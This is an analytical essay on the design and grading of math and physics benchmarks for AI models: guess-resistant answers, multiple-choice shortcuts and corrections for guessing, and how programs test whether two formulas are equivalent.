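*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) requires its problems to be "guessproof", meaning that the chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematical work should be below 1%. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects. Reviewers check that each problem is guessproof and look for shortcuts that would bypass the intended reasoning.

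A 1% limit on the chance of a correct guess is very loose for uninformed guesses. If the answer is exactly 1,000,000 and the guesses are whole numbers spread over three powers of ten, the chance of a correct guess is about one in seven million. The limit also has to cover informed guesses, but their chance of being correct is much harder to estimate, and the announcement gives no method for it.

Chung and colleagues apply a broader rule to TPBench: a model whose reasoning is wrong should not be able to guess the answer or remember it from the literature. They concede that they can't enforce this strictly because researchers disagree about what counts as guessable, so they add notes to problems where they know of a weakness. Zhu and colleagues look for a system and a quantity for which right and wrong reasoning lead to different results. Their answers usually include at least one number or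 formula specific to that system, such as a large integer or a decimal to several places.

When OpenAI's o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, one of the benchmark's own makers, Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI, expressed doubt about the result. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* quoted him as attributing most of the "solutions" in Tier 3, then the hardest tier, and many in Tier 2 to "heuristic shortcuts". The blog's writer asked what this meant and had not heard back, so the remark can't be used to count guesses. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that in OpenAI's tests, o3-mini solved 28% of Tier 3, barely below its average for the whole benchmark. Shortcuts that made hard problems easy would explain this, but so would problems that needed fewer ideas than their writers supposed, which is the explanation the essay favours.

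Second Thoughts also mentions that o3 had 1,000 tries at each problem. The effect on guessing depends on how the tries are combined. If one success in 1,000 were enough, a guess with a 1% chance per try would almost certainly succeed at least once, and one with a 0.1% chance would do so 63% of the time. If the most common answer counts instead, a correct guess helps only if the model makes it more often than any other answer. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists a statistic of the first kind, an October 2025 finding that 57% of FrontierMath problems had been solved at least once. Each further run gives every unsolved problem another chance to be solved by luck, so guessing can inflate this figure more than the score of any single run.

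Lucky guesses explain very little when a model gets only two runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight in total. If a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right, guessing on the 42 problems the model missed in the first run should have produced fewer than 0.42 correct answers on average in the second. Ordinary variation between runs is a better explanation for the two extra problems. Five of the eight came from the 20 problems whose solutions Epoch AI keeps from OpenAI, so leaked answers are an unlikely source.

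Those scores are now out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% for that model on the revised Tier 4. The tier has 41 private problems, so the score matches 40 correct answers. OpenAI reports the best result at any effort setting, so luck may have raised the score slightly, but blind guessing could not plausibly produce 40 correct answers out of 41.

### Conjecture, memory and the cost of exactness

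A hard-to-guess answer does not prevent a model from finding the right formula without proving it. In the circle puzzle, the counts 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 fit a doubling rule, but they also fit exactly one polynomial of degree four:

$$R(n) = 1 + \binom{n}{2} + \binom{n}{4}$$

The polynomial fitted to the five counts is the correct formula, so a model that uses it gets 5,036 for 20 points and full marks, even with no argument for why a polynomial should work. Asking for a large case catches a model that guessed the wrong formula, but not one that guessed the right formula from the same evidence.

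*Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, describes eleven independent runs of one model on a Tier 4 problem of his own. The answer was a large integer, and the official solution took seven steps. In three runs the model extrapolated from small cases and submitted numbers that were 6.4%, 6.5% and 6.8% too high. In two it wrongly concluded that nothing satisfied the conditions and submitted zero. In the other six it submitted code, and one of those submissions was correct.

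An exact comparison therefore gave the model one success in eleven. A 5% band would have given the same score, but a 7% band would have accepted the three extrapolations and raised it to four in eleven. Those three errors are nearly identical, whereas the formula for blind guessing assumes that errors scatter independently. Naskręcki suggests that the runs shared one faulty approximation.

In the successful run the model called its answer "our best guess", but by Naskręcki's scoring it had found all seven steps, so luck is a poor explanation. The model was unsure partly because it could not run its code for the required value within the session. Naskręcki produced the analysis with Claude Code, and one of its averages does not match its own table, so it should be read with some caution. It gives the six code submissions a mean of 3.4 steps, but their individual scores average 4.0.

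A model can also give a correct answer by recalling it instead of deriving it. In one TPBench problem the solution resembles a published derivation of the spacetime around a rotating black hole. On one attempt o3-mini recognised the source and wrote down an answer "after a (lengthy) calculation" that it never showed. Nobody would guess such a complex formula by chance, but a model that has read it can recall it. Changing a known problem is a better safeguard than requiring a complex answer. Another question, about the magnetic moment of a particle, added a factor of 1/√2 to one of the interactions. The model recalled the standard result and ignored the factor. Since the effect depends on the square of the interaction strength, the recalled contribution was twice the correct one, which is outside any sensible band.

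Unsolved problems have no reference answer, so graders have to check for properties that a solution should have. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of open problems, each with its own verification program, and some of these programs accept strong numerical evidence in place of a proof. For instance, a system may show that it can factor certain very large integers within a time limit. Experts believe this is impossible without a general breakthrough, but success on the test cases would not prove that the method always works. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) avoids this problem by requiring a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If the grader marked only the verdict, true or false, a coin toss would be right half the time. The drawback is that a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean.

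Requiring long exact answers also causes more false rejections. Ordinary computer arithmetic is accurate to about 16 significant digits. If a correct calculation ends by subtracting two numbers that agree in their first five digits, only about 11 reliable digits remain, and CritPt requires 12 where the result is exact. FrontierMath takes its answers as Python functions and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, allows each function 30 seconds to run, so a correct program that needs a minute scores zero.

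An unfamiliar answer is also harder for a reviewer to check at a glance. A reviewer who expects 1/2 by symmetry will notice 1/3 in the answer file, but a wrong fifteen-digit integer looks much like the right one. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from second reviews that about one FrontierMath problem in 20 contained an error. The June 2026 revision corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12. The published changelog does not separate wrong answers from badly worded questions, so it is unclear how many of the errors were harder to spot because of guess-resistant design. Where the stored integer was wrong, any model that solved the problem correctly would lose the mark.

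## What does multiple choice add to the score?

Multiple choice avoids most of the trouble with tolerances, notation and precision, because the grader only has to check a letter. But the model only has to pick the reference answer out of a list that includes several wrong ones, which can be much easier than solving the problem.

### The guessing floor and its correction

With k options, a model that picks at random is right 1/k of the time. This is the guessing floor, 25% for four options and 10% for ten. The classical correction assumes that a test-taker either knows an answer or guesses blindly among all k options. For every k − 1 wrong guesses there should then be about one lucky one. If R answers are right and W are wrong, the number of known answers is about

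$$S = R - \frac{W}{k-1}$$

Suppose a model answers every question and scores 70%. With four options, getting 30% wrong implies that it guessed another 10% correctly, so it knew 60%. With ten options, it would have guessed only about 3.3% correctly, so it knew about 67%.

The assumption behind this is weak. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called it "usually totally implausible". A test-taker who doesn't know the answer can often rule out some of the options, and Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, works out what that is worth. Take 15 four-option questions, and a student who knows none of the answers but can discard one wrong option each time. The student should get 5 right and 10 wrong. The correction deducts 3⅓ points, which leaves 1⅔ points for no known answers at all. In general, someone who discards e options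 and guesses among the rest keeps an average of

$$\frac{e}{(k-e)(k-1)}$$

points per question after the correction. Discarding two options out of four is worth a third of a point.

If the model that scored 70% can always narrow the questions it can't answer down to two options, it guesses half of them correctly and knew the answers to only 40% of all the questions. This is true with either four or ten options, so the corrected figures of 60% and 67% are both far too high.

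The correction can also subtract too much. Wrong options often reproduce common mistakes, and a model that makes one of those mistakes will find its result in the list and choose it without guessing. If a model solved 70% of the questions and made such mistakes on all the others, the four-option correction would wrongly subtract 10 points.

None of this affects the ranking of models that answer every question, because the correction preserves the order of their scores. It does matter when someone compares a multiple-choice score with a free-answer score. Frary warns against treating a corrected score as an estimate of what the same person would get on a fill-in-the-blank test.

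### Shortcuts to the right letter

In physics, units and limiting cases can eliminate options quickly. Suppose two masses hang from the ends of a light string over a frictionless pulley, m₁ being the heavier, and the question asks for their acceleration. The options are:

- (m₁ − m₂)g
- g m₁/(m₁ + m₂)
- g(m₁ + m₂)/(m₁ − m₂)
- g(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂)

The first option is a force, not an acceleration. If the masses are equal, nothing should accelerate, but the second option gives g/2 and the third grows without limit. That leaves only the last option, so the solver can choose it without writing down an equation of motion. A question writer could block this route by including g(m₁² − m₂²)/(m₁² + m₂²), which has the right units, is zero for equal masses and equals g when m₂ is zero.

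Other problems are harder to solve than to check. A model that cannot integrate ln x can differentiate each option until it finds the one whose derivative is ln x, which is x ln x − x. Checking each option also works for the roots of an equation or the solution of a differential equation.

Sometimes the options are enough without the question. For *SymPyBench*, a set of about 15,000 university physics problems, Imani, Moon and colleagues (2026) had a language model produce wrong formulas by making small changes to the right one, such as flipping a sign or dropping a term. One of their examples offers four pairs of values for the angular acceleration and stopping time of a fan:

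| Option | Angular acceleration | Stopping time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.16 rad/s² | 0.327 s |
| B | 5.16 rad/s² | 0.654 s |
| C | 10.32 rad/s² | 0.327 s |
| D | 5.16 rad/s² | −0.327 s |

Choosing the most common acceleration, 5.16, and the most common time, 0.327, gives A, the correct answer. This shortcut tends to work when the three wrong options are altered copies of the correct one.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this information the options contain. They trained a small language model to choose the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on new questions. On MMLU-Pro, a ten-option benchmark covering many subjects, it was right 41% of the time, against 10% for chance. This shows that the clues exist, but not that a model uses them when it takes the test normally.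 Without the training, the same model scored 23% from the options alone.

The problem may be smaller in mathematics. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, gave 27 models the answer options from 15 benchmarks without the questions. The best model scored 13 percentage points above chance overall, but most of the sets where models scored below chance were originally free-answer problems. For several of those sets, including competition problems from the MATH benchmark, the wrong options were real mistakes made by other models, so they were not all variations on a single original answer.

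### A hidden tolerance band

A model can also earn the mark with inaccurate work when the options are numeric. Suppose the options are 2, 4, 8 and 16, the answer is 4, and a model's calculation comes out 30% too high, at 5.2. The nearest option is still 4. If the model always takes the nearest option, any result between 3 and 6 earns the mark, a band from 25% too low to 50% too high. If the answer is 16, any result above 12 earns the mark. The spacing of the options therefore sets a tolerance, though whoever wrote the question may not have thought of it that way.

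*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model's free answer to a problem was far off, its multiple-choice response often reached the same wrong value and then selected the nearest option. In the clearest cases, the response stated that the calculated value was not on the list.

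Options can also expose a mistake. If a model calculates 5.2 and that value isn't among the options, the mismatch shows that it has made an error, which a free-answer question would not have revealed. Chandak and colleagues observed that models typically solve a multiple-choice problem as if it were open, and if their result doesn't match any option, they try again or work through the options one by one. This second chance may matter more than rounding to the nearest option. Raman and colleagues examined questions that reasoning models (those trained to work at length before answering) got right with options and wrong without. They could attribute only about 23% of these to choosing the option closest to the model's own free answer, compared with 86% for one small model without such training.

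Well-chosen options can be stricter than an ordinary band, though. A 5% band let the small-angle formula pass for a pendulum swinging 30° to each side. But if the options for a 1 m pendulum include both that formula's 2.01 s and the correct 2.04 s, a model that omits the correction picks the wrong letter. The drawback is that seeing both values may prompt the model to apply a correction it would otherwise have omitted.

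### The same problems with and without options

Removing the options is the obvious way to measure what they add to the score. *SymPyBench* has questions with numeric options, with formulas as options, and with free answers. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the models that Imani and colleagues tested, scored 65.2% with numeric options, 95.7% with formulas and 57.7% on free answers.

Those totals are a poor guide to the effect of the format because the free-answer questions average two to three parts, all of which the model must get right, while the multiple-choice versions exist only for one-part problems. When each part is scored separately, Maverick's free-answer score rises to 65.7%, and the advantage of numeric options disappears. Llama 4 Scout did better on free-answer parts (53.3%) than with numeric options (47.6%), but Llama 3.1 405B did much worse (36.6% against 59.4%). The formula options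 remove the arithmetic and unit conversion, so they test something different.

Imani and colleagues also looked at problems that appear in all three formats. When Maverick had failed the free-response version, it chose the right number 60.2% of the time and the right formula 95.5% of the time. They infer that many of its failures came from producing and formatting a full answer rather than from misunderstanding the physics, though they acknowledge that the options can supply hints. A fair test would also repeat the free-response question, because Maverick would get some of the failed problems right on a second attempt.

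Chandak and colleagues gave one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the hardest problems in MATH as both multiple-choice and free-answer questions, then compared the marks question by question. They took a rule-based program's marks on the free answers as the truth and measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Multiple choice reached only 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model had picked the right letter but failed to produce the answer itself. A small language model that compared the free answers with the reference answers reached 0.97, but this was an easier test because it marked the same responses as the rule-based program. The multiple-choice figure also includes ordinary variation between two attempts, although that alone would not make 85% of the disagreements go the same way.

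In a stricter version, the model had to judge each option true or false separately. It scored about 50%, almost the same as its free-answer accuracy of about 52%, but π was only 0.43 because the model often got a problem right in one format and wrong in the other.

Raman and colleagues report the largest differences, with models of more than about 50 billion parameters scoring 30 to 40 points higher when given options. Some of that gain comes from their free-answer grader, which rounds the reference answer to as many decimal places as the model gives and then requires an exact match. For the diver's fall, with a reference of 1.43 s, it would accept 1.4 and reject the more accurate 1.4286. OpenAI's o3, whose size is not public, scored 77.3% without options, so options could have added at most 22.7 points. Guessing at random among four options on the questions it missed would have added about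 5.7 points.

Ran and colleagues dealt with both guessing and strictness. They used 670 problems from *ATMOSSCI-BENCH* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which has 67 question templates in atmospheric and related sciences, each with ten sets of numbers. The model chose from four lettered options in one condition, and in the other it saw no options and wrote a program to calculate the answer. The table gives the results for the three models that Ran and colleagues themselves tested in both conditions.

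| Model | Options | Options, corrected for guessing | No options, 5% band | No options, 20% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 49.6% | 53.0% |

Widening the band from 5% to 20% added at most 3.4 points, so near misses explain very little. Faulty reference answers explain more. An audit rejected 19 of the 67 templates, and removing them raised the free-answer scores by 6 to 18 points but the multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6. Even when the stored answer is wrong, a model given a list of options can still choose the one closest to its own result, so multiple choice can hide defects in a benchmark as well as weaknesses in a model.

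With the faulty templates removed, the gap across six models was 12 to 27 points after correcting for guessing. This is a better estimate than the 39 points at the top of the published range, but it still includes effects other than seeing the options. Some problems ask for several quantities, and a model can answer them all with one letter in multiple choice, but its program has to get each one right. Having to write code may also have lowered the scores of the weakest models. This is unlikely for the stronger models, because they scored about the same in prose as in code on another set of problems.

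There is also a gap on questions with answers in words. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) removed the options from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each. The average score of 11 models fell from 66% to 51%, and the best score fell from 91% to 77%. The classical correction for guessing would lower 66% to 55% and 91% to 88%, so blind guessing could account for most of the fall in the average score but little of the fall in the best score.

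Some of these questions may be unclear without their options. When Chandak and colleagues kept only the GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro questions that were specific enough to answer without options and had a single answer, they lost more than half. Scores on the remaining GPQA Diamond questions still fell by over 20% when the options were removed. On medical questions, all twelve current models in *From Small to Large* (2026), including GPT-5.6 Luna, also did significantly worse without options.

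### The case for keeping the options

Despite these gaps, multiple choice has an advantage in marking. The diver response lost its mark for writing dV/dt instead of d²x/dt², which could not have happened with multiple choice because a letter has no notation to misread. Options can also settle an ambiguous question. If CritPt's problem 44 had listed only one of the two possible energies, that option could have shown which convention the author meant.

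Li and colleagues used multiple choice for their main set of questions because marking is automatic and unambiguous. Their open-ended questions needed three graders in sequence. The first checked numbers and units with a 5% tolerance, the second checked formulas, and the third, a model, judged any answer the first two did not accept.

Multiple choice makes false rejection rare, but it can still happen when the key is wrong, two options are defensible, or the grader finds no letter. Ran and colleagues had to leave out the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V4-flash because it gave no letter on a large fraction of the questions.

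Multiple choice is less certain to save money. Marking a letter costs almost nothing, but models write longer responses when given options. Across 17 models, Chandak and colleagues found that the whole evaluation cost no less with multiple choice than with free answers and a model judge. This cost comparison does not measure the judge's reliability.

### More options, or better use of them

*SuperGPQA* (2025) has 26,529 graduate-level questions with an average of 9.67 options, and about 42% of them require calculation. Blind guessing would score close to 10%. The best model in the original tests, DeepSeek-R1, scored 61.8%, or 57.4% after the classical correction for guessing. With four options per question, the same knowledge plus blind guessing would have given a score of about 68%.

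Extra options can also narrow the hidden tolerance band if they fall between the correct answer and its neighbours. Ten options in equal ratios from 2 to 16 would include 3.17 and 5.04 on either side of 4. A model that calculated 5.2 would then choose 5.04 and lose the mark, and the band around 4 would shrink to between 10% below and 13% above. Adding 32, 64 and 128 to the original four options would not change that band.

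Good wrong options are hard to write in bulk. *SuperGPQA* reports that its crowd-sourced annotators were poor at judging generated options, and if an added option happens to be correct, a model that picks it is wrongly marked down. Generated options may also be easier to recognise. When Chandak and colleagues trained their model on the options alone, it scored 39% on the four-option benchmark MMLU and 41% on its ten-option successor, MMLU-Pro. Corrected for guessing, those scores are 19% and 34%. On *SuperGPQA* the model scored 34% before correction.

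Another approach is to hide the options until the model has finished its working, then show them and ask for a letter straight away. Raman and colleagues found that these scores remained a good guide to free-answer performance. The approach doesn't work for reasoning models that cannot answer without further thought, because they start reasoning about the options.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed et al., 2026) pools the existing options from several related questions into one list, and the model must choose an answer to each question from that list. With five four-option questions, the chance of guessing the whole group correctly falls from about one in 1,000 to one in 1.9 million. A model that recognises the right answers should score the same, so any fall in its score indicates how much it had relied on eliminating the original wrong options. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash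 fell only from 89.8% to 88.6%, while the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B fell from 42.6% to 25.0%. On GPQA, even Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 7.5 points.

When Eltahir and colleagues instead filled the longer list with correct answers to unrelated reading comprehension questions, every text model did at least as well as under ordinary multiple choice, so the length of the list was not itself the obstacle. The result also suggests a limit on combining answer lists in physics. If one question asks for a wavelength, another for a mass and a third for a voltage, a model can use the units to sort the combined list back into the original sets. The questions in a group would therefore need to ask for the same kind of quantity on a similar scale.

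## How does a program tell that two formulas are the same?

A grader for free answers has to recognise formulas in unfamiliar notation, which a multiple-choice grader never has to do. It usually compares the model's answer with the reference answer as text first, then parses both into algebraic expressions and tries to simplify their difference to zero. Some graders also evaluate both expressions at random points and compare the numbers.

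### One formula through four checks

Suppose a question asks how fast an object is falling at time t after its release from rest, if air resistance is proportional to the square of its speed. With v_T for the terminal speed, the reference answer is

$$v = v_T \tanh\!\left(\frac{gt}{v_T}\right)$$

and a model answers

$$v = v_T\,\frac{e^{2gt/v_T}-1}{e^{2gt/v_T}+1}$$

These are the same function, but they share few characters. A grader normalises text before comparing it. The routine for *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a benchmark of university competition problems, tidies spaces and thousands separators, removes the box around the final answer, expands typesetting shorthand and strips words such as "degrees". The two formulas still look different after these changes, so the text comparison fails. Normalisation can also introduce errors. Removing the word "degrees" makes an answer of 45 degrees look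 like 45 radians, and a careless rule for separators could turn the list "1,200", meaning 1 and 200, into twelve hundred.

The parser then converts each answer from LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics, into an expression that algebra software can manipulate. LaTeX records how a formula looks, so the parser has to guess some of its meaning. In the falling-object formulas, gt could be a product or a single symbol, and e could be Euler's number or the charge of an electron. A wrong guess about one answer makes the program treat equal formulas as different. The *Putnam-AXIOM* grader marks a response wrong if either answer fails to parse. Xin audited one cascade whose only errors on rewritten reference answers came from failing to parse them.

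*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) gives three pairs of equal formulas that SymPy-based checkers rejected. In the first, the reference answer is −4ni with an upright i for the imaginary unit, and the model wrote −4in with an italic i. In the second, the formulas use different letters for the index of an infinite product, and the reference answer begins with the words "The generating function is". The third pair is a probability density with its terms in a different order. The paper attributes the rejection to the order, but SymPy sorts the terms of sums and products automatically, so the conditions attached to both answers, u > 0 and v real, are a more likely cause.

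If both falling-object formulas parse correctly, the grader subtracts one from the other and tries to simplify the result to zero. The proof is short. By definition, with z = gt/v_T,

$$\tanh z = \frac{e^{z}-e^{-z}}{e^{z}+e^{-z}}$$

and multiplying top and bottom by e^z gives the model's fraction. But the software has to find this route among many possible rewritings. If it stops with something other than zero, either the formulas differ or it has missed the proof, and the *Putnam-AXIOM* grader rejects the answer in both cases.

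A program can avoid searching for a proof by evaluating both formulas at randomly chosen values. With g = 9.8 m/s², v_T = 50 m/s and t = 3 s, both give 26.42 m/s. If they also agreed at a few more points, a coincidence would be very unlikely.

Ansari and colleagues found an error in PHYBench, whose grader compares the structure of formulas. The question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P that support a fourth. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), the reference was √6P/18, and the grader gave no credit. Evaluating both formulas at even one value of P would have prevented the error, since both are 0.136 when P = 1.

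### Why no algorithm settles every case

Better simplification software can reduce missed proofs but can't eliminate them. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether an expression is zero for all values of x. His theorem covers expressions built from x, rational numbers, π and ln 2 using addition, multiplication, and the sine, exponential and absolute value functions, which can be nested.

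The idea is easiest to see from a related result, completed in 1970. No algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Since sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, it is possible to combine a polynomial with sines into a function F that falls below 1 somewhere if the equation has a whole-number solution and never does otherwise. Now consider

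$$|1-F| + (1-F)$$

The two terms cancel wherever F is at least 1, and their sum is positive wherever F is below 1. The expression is therefore zero everywhere exactly when the equation has no solution. A program that could always recognise zero could also tell whether the equation has a solution, which no program can do in every case. Richardson's full proof also reduces the several variables to one.

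Answers to physics problems are rarely so contrived, and many belong to families of formulas for which a known method always decides whether two are equal. Ratios of polynomials are one such family, since a program can compare two of them by multiplying out. Both falling-object formulas can be written this way, because substituting y for e^{gt/v_T} turns each into v_T(y² − 1)/(y² + 1).

For polynomials, random evaluation is almost as good as a proof, because a polynomial that is not identically zero has few zeros. In one variable, a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to several variables. If P is a nonzero polynomial of total degree d, and each variable takes a value drawn independently and uniformly from a finite set S of numbers, then

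$$\Pr[P = 0] \le \frac{d}{|S|}$$

Suppose two formulas differ by a polynomial of degree 10, and the grader picks test values at random from a million integers. The chance that the formulas match at one random point is at most 1 in 100,000, and the chance that they match at two is at most 1 in ten billion.

The lemma assumes exact arithmetic. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds, so the grader needs a tolerance, and a wrong formula can fall within that tolerance over a wide range of inputs. A model that assumes air resistance is proportional to speed, rather than to speed squared, would answer v_T(1 − e^{−gt/v_T}). After 3 seconds this formula gives 22.2 m/s instead of the correct 26.4 m/s, but both formulas approach v_T as t grows. If the grader draws g, t and v_T uniformly between 0 and 100, about 80% of the points have gt/v_T above 10, where the formulas differ by less than 0.005%. With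 a tolerance of 0.01% and only three points, the grader would accept the wrong formula more than half the time.

*ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for programs that discover equations from data, compared simplification with random evaluation. For each formula, the researchers made an equal partner by having SymPy expand or factor it, and an unequal one by replacing a variable x with x + 1. On a collection of physics formulas, both methods classified every pair correctly. Simplification took 2.55 seconds on average, and evaluation at 1,000 random points took 0.03 seconds. The speed advantage is convincing, but the accuracy test was easy, because SymPy only had to undo its own rewriting and a shift of 1 changes most formulas noticeably. The paper mentions a harder pair, x² and x² + log x, which noisy data cannot separate when x is large. At x = 100 they differ by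 0.046%.

### Branch cuts, domains and timeouts

The frequency of a mass m on a spring of stiffness k is √(k/m), which a model might write as √(km)/m. The two are equal for any real spring, since m is positive. But SymPy by default lets a symbol stand for any complex number, and for negative m the forms have opposite signs, so SymPy correctly does not simplify their difference to zero. Random evaluation at negative masses would also reject the answer. The grader has to declare k and m positive before comparing the formulas.

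The trouble arises because a square root has two possible values and software returns one of them by convention. The choice jumps along a line called a branch cut. Logarithms and inverse trigonometric functions have branch cuts too, and sometimes the jump exposes a real mistake. The lag of an oscillator behind the force that drives it is

$$\delta = \frac{\pi}{2} - \arctan\frac{\omega_0^2-\omega^2}{\gamma\omega}$$

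where ω is the driving frequency, ω₀ the natural frequency and γ the damping. A common alternative is arctan(γω/(ω₀² − ω²)). It agrees below the natural frequency, but above it the standard arctangent is too small by π. A grader that samples only low frequencies would miss the error.

A grader that samples points outside a formula's domain can reject correct answers, and one that samples too little of the domain can accept wrong ones. For example, if the reference answer for the potential on the two sides of a charged sheet is proportional to |x|, a grader that tests only positive x will also accept an answer with x in place of |x|.

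When Kahlmeyer and colleagues generate data, their program searches for a safe region by finding one point where the formula is valid and expanding a box around it until the formula fails. For log(5 − √(x² + y²)), which is defined only inside a circle of radius 5, the resulting box has x between ±4.47 and y between ±2.22. That box covers about half of the circle, so a grader using it would not detect a disagreement in the other half.

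They also state that a numerical check cannot reject equal formulas, which is true in principle but can fail in computer arithmetic. Once gt/v_T exceeds about 355, the exponential in the model's falling-object formula is too large for an ordinary floating-point number. The fraction then becomes infinity divided by infinity, which evaluates to "not a number", while the tanh formula still gives v_T.

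Simplification can also take a very long time. The *Putnam-AXIOM* grader stops after five seconds and counts a timeout as a wrong answer, so the same response could get a lower mark on a slower computer. Random evaluation is fast enough to serve as a fallback.

### What physics adds

If the model measures height upwards, the falling object's velocity is −v_T tanh(gt/v_T). This is correct for that axis, but subtracting the reference answer does not give zero. A grader could ignore overall signs, but then it would also accept real sign errors. Relativity has a similar ambiguity, since the square of a particle's four-momentum is m² in one common convention and −m² in the other. It is better to state the convention in the question, as Zhu and colleagues do in CritPt, where they also specify symbols and units.

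A program can reject a correct formula if it lacks the definitions or conventions that connect the formula to the reference answer. The energy of a photon is hf or ħω, but algebra software treats h, f, ħ and ω as unrelated quantities until someone supplies ω = 2πf and ħ = h/2π. Particle physicists often set the speed of light to one and write E² = p² + m² instead of E² = p²c² + m²c⁴. Substituting c = 1 in both answers makes them match, but the program then can't detect a missing or misplaced c.

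Equal answers can also be written in different units. *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* (2025) lists 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ m and 600 nm among the equal answers that existing graders mishandled. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026), which describes a system for checking the steps of scientific solutions, uses a software library called Pint to treat joules and kg·m²/s² as interchangeable. But two quantities with matching units can still be different, since torque has the same dimensions as energy.

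In the PHYSICS paper's other example, the reference formula is −10⁹α/(2 ln 3 · ω), and the model worked out the constants and wrote −4.557 × 10⁸ α/ω. The paper treats the two as equivalent, but the coefficient should be 4.551 × 10⁸, so the model is off by 0.13%. Simplifying one formula minus the other will therefore never give zero. Random evaluation accepts the answer with a tolerance of 1% and rejects it with 0.1%, so the choice of tolerance matters as much for formulas as for numbers.

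Some questions have several correct answers that are not algebraically equal. Multiplying a quantum state ψ by e^{iφ}, where φ is a constant, has no measurable effect, so a grader should compute the overlap of the two normalised states and accept if its magnitude is 1. A potential energy is fixed only up to an added constant, so the grader should check that the difference between the two formulas is constant. ERBench accepts any pair whose difference or ratio is constant, which suits discovering equations. In a physics grader, the same rule would accept π√(L/g) for the period of a pendulum, which is half the correct value.

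General solutions are harder to compare. An oscillation can be written as A cos ωt + B sin ωt or C cos(ωt + φ), each with two arbitrary constants. Subtracting one formula from the other doesn't show whether they are equivalent, because A and B are not the same constants as C and φ. The grader could instead check that both formulas satisfy the equation of motion and can match any starting position and velocity.

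A list of energy levels is correct in any order, so the grader should match the elements regardless of position. Order matters for the coordinates of a point. The brackets alone don't show which rule applies, because authors use them inconsistently.

Whether an approximation is acceptable depends on what the question asks for. Shortly after release, the falling object's speed is about gt. If the question asks for the leading behaviour at small t, a grader can check that the ratio of the answer to gt tends to 1 as t tends to zero. The full tanh formula passes this test, but so does v_T sin(gt/v_T), which is wrong at later times, so the test is suitable only when the question asks for this limiting behaviour.

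These tools are of little use in some areas of physics. *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (2025) notes that SymPy has no general-purpose tools for tensor calculus in arbitrary spacetimes or for path integrals. For some problems, CritPt asks for a function and runs test cases on it, but this helps only when the answer reduces to numbers.

### How often graders reject correct answers

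Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured the errors of three widely used scripted graders on real model responses. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets and collected two responses per problem. GPT-4o decided whether each response matched the reference answer. Two people independently labelled 1,000 examples, including some from a general-science dataset, and agreed closely with GPT-4o.

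The main results are for responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model. Precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was at least 0.99 for every grader on every mathematics dataset. Recall, the share of correct answers that the grader accepted, was lower:

| Grader | Recall, average of four mathematics datasets | Recall, hardest mathematics dataset | Recall, general science |
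|---|---|---|---|
| VERL, mainly text matching | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math, parses LaTeX | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face, parses LaTeX | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The graders therefore rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science, where precision was still at least 0.98. In one example, the reference answer is the binomial coefficient "n choose 4" and the model wrote n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24; in another, the reference is π/4 and the model wrote 45°. Huang and colleagues attribute the low recall in science to more varied and less structured answers. They also found that recall was lower for stronger models, because these solve more of the complex problems whose answers are hard to match.

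The high precision figure depends on the reference answers being correct. GPT-4o compared each response with its reference answer, so a wrong answer that matched a wrong reference counted as correct.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how many of a marking script's rejections were wrong. They had a smaller reasoning model answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times and marked the responses with a script called Prime Verifier. It rejected 226,000 responses that had a properly boxed answer. Two language models then marked these again. Both called 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct, and Xu and colleagues counted these as false rejections. A manual check of 200 found only one mistake.

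Words in the answer were the most common cause of false rejections, as when the reference is "Any odd number of participants" and the model writes "odd". Formatting came next, then notation, such as k < −5 for the interval (−∞, −5). Some of the published examples are generous, and a stricter reviewer would have counted fewer false rejections. In one example, 1.3% counts as equal to 1.27%, and in another, a list counts as correct even though it is missing the number 10.

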